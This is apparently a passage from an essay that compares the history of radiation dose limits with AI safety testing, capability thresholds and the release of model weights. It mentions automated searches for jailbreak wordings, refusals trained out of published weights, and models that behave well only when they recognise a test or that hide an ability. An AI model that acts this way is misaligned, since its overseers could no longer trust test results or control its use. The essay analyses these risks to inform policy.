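People who want to misuse a model search for gaps in its safeguards, whereas X-rays leak through a gap in lead shielding whether or not anyone is looking for it. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets a dangerous request past a model's filters. An ordinary user would rarely come across it, but an attacker who automatically tries 10,000 different wordings has a 63% chance of getting through. A developer could therefore measure the failure rate in ordinary use perfectly and still badly underestimate the danger from an attacker. Testers can reduce this error by searching for gaps themselves, so the problem weakens the evidence from tests but doesn't make it worthless.

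Developers may also game a measurement if a limit depends on it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue that a common limit on pretraining loss would be good, but less good than other ways to slow development. Gaming is one of their concerns. They note that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text less well, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. They still consider loss harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument for safety, because loss is a definite number.

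People could distort radiation measurements too, as Flinn may have done by testing the dial painters from too far away. Independent testers who follow a fixed procedure are a good defence against this, for AI as well as for radium.

Tests are less useful if the model behaves differently during them than in real use. Radium emitted the same radiation whether or not Flinn was measuring it. But if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, then 10,000 clean tests that it recognises are no better evidence of safety than one. A developer therefore cannot argue as Wintz did, from a lack of observed harm to a safe level, unless it has good reason to think that the model cannot tell tests from real use.

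When a test reveals a dangerous ability, the result is still good evidence, because a model cannot fake a working exploit. Developers can rely less on a test that finds nothing, because a model can hide an ability.

### Models that change after release

A roentgen did the same damage in 1934 as in 1990, so when the ICRP revised its risk estimates, it could still use data on people exposed decades earlier. A model's abilities are less stable. Ziosi and colleagues point out that they depend on the prompts, tools and other systems people use with the model. Users keep improving these after the developer has finished testing, and further training can add new abilities.

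If a company runs a model on its own computers, the difference from radiation means only that test results go out of date and the company has to repeat the tests. It can then tighten the filters or withdraw the model. Radiation protection also had to deal with a changing hazard when new X-ray machines produced more penetrating rays, and the American subcommittee took this into account in its 1948 limits.

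Published weights are a much harder case because anyone can download them, train away the refusals and pass on copies, and the developer cannot recall them. According to one of the works that Hatz reviews, this risk has no direct nuclear parallel, and published weights could undermine attempts to control AI through the supply of chips. Nobody could recall fallout either, but the strontium-90 in it decays, whereas people can copy a file as often as they like. A published model may become less dangerous as defences improve, or more dangerous as people build better tools for it.

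Radiation limits improved mainly because committees revised them. They set a limit on thin evidence and lowered it when they learned more, and every worker could be better protected from then on. But if a developer lowers a capability threshold after publishing a model's weights, the new threshold protects people only from later models. When deciding whether to publish, the developer therefore has to allow for every improvement that users might make afterwards. The safety margin may have to be large, since Apollo Research expected better tools and prompts alone to raise scores sharply.

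### The speed of AI progress

The international limit for workers fell from about 500 mSv a year in 1934 to 20 mSv in 1990, halving about every 12 years on average. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months. The early international radiation committee met every three years, at the radiology congresses. At the estimated rate, time horizons would double ten times between meetings, and the longest would rise from 27 hours to nearly 28,000 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work. Testers could not time people on tasks that long, so the measure would become unusable long before then.

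The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

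At the current pace, a developer could be wrong about a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 and be only a little over four months out on when models will reach a given level. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time itself.

Radiation limits fell because committees learned more about a hazard that stayed the same, while AI task horizons are growing because the models are becoming more capable. But a model that can complete tasks a thousand times as long is not necessarily a thousand times as dangerous.

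AI development moves too fast for regulators to set the next threshold using long follow-up studies. Among British radiologists who registered after 1920, researchers found a clear excess of cancer deaths only in those registered for more than 40 years. Even a five-year study of an AI model would mostly describe a model that nobody was still developing. Such a study could still reveal slow harms and show whether the law had worked.

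AI developers also get some evidence much faster than radiologists did. A cyberattack can do damage within hours, and OpenAI needed less than a month to confirm that Astra had reached the Critical level. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 in the three to six months between Anthropic's risk reports. That is a lot of change, but each report is still useful for the next.

Steady growth would also help developers to prepare. If safeguards take nine months to build, horizons double two and a half times in that period, which is 5.7-fold growth, so the developer has to start work when its models are at about a sixth of the dangerous level. Kaplan notes that developers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, which gives them some further warning.

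But progress may accelerate. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, horizons would grow 32-fold in nine months, so the developer would have to start at 1/32 of the dangerous level. A fixed margin is therefore much riskier for AI than it was for X-rays.

### The missing natural background

The committees could compare their limits with natural radiation, as Failla's subcommittee did in Handbook 59. The average nuclear power worker's dose of 0.18 mSv a year, for example, is about what a person receives from nature in four weeks.

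Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, also compared nuclear power with everyday dangers. Khlaaf and Myers West quote his proposed upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the same as the risks of routine living. He set designers a much stricter target, about a hundredth of the smallest risk everyone faces from natural hazards.

People have no natural exposure to AI models, but Starr's approach requires only a natural rate of the harm. Suppose the chance of a natural pandemic as bad as COVID-19 is 1% a year. A hundredth of that is one in 10,000, which happens to be the figure Koessler and colleagues used as an illustration for biological weapons. Developers cannot yet estimate the risk well enough to show that they meet such a limit. For a model that escapes human control, there is no natural rate to start from.

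The lack of a natural background is the least serious of these differences. A natural level is not necessarily safe. Under the linear model, 75 years of natural radiation at 2.5 mSv a year carries a 0.9% risk of fatal cancer. Mutscheller, Wintz and the radium committee also chose their limits without using a natural background, although others later used it to explain how large a permitted dose was.
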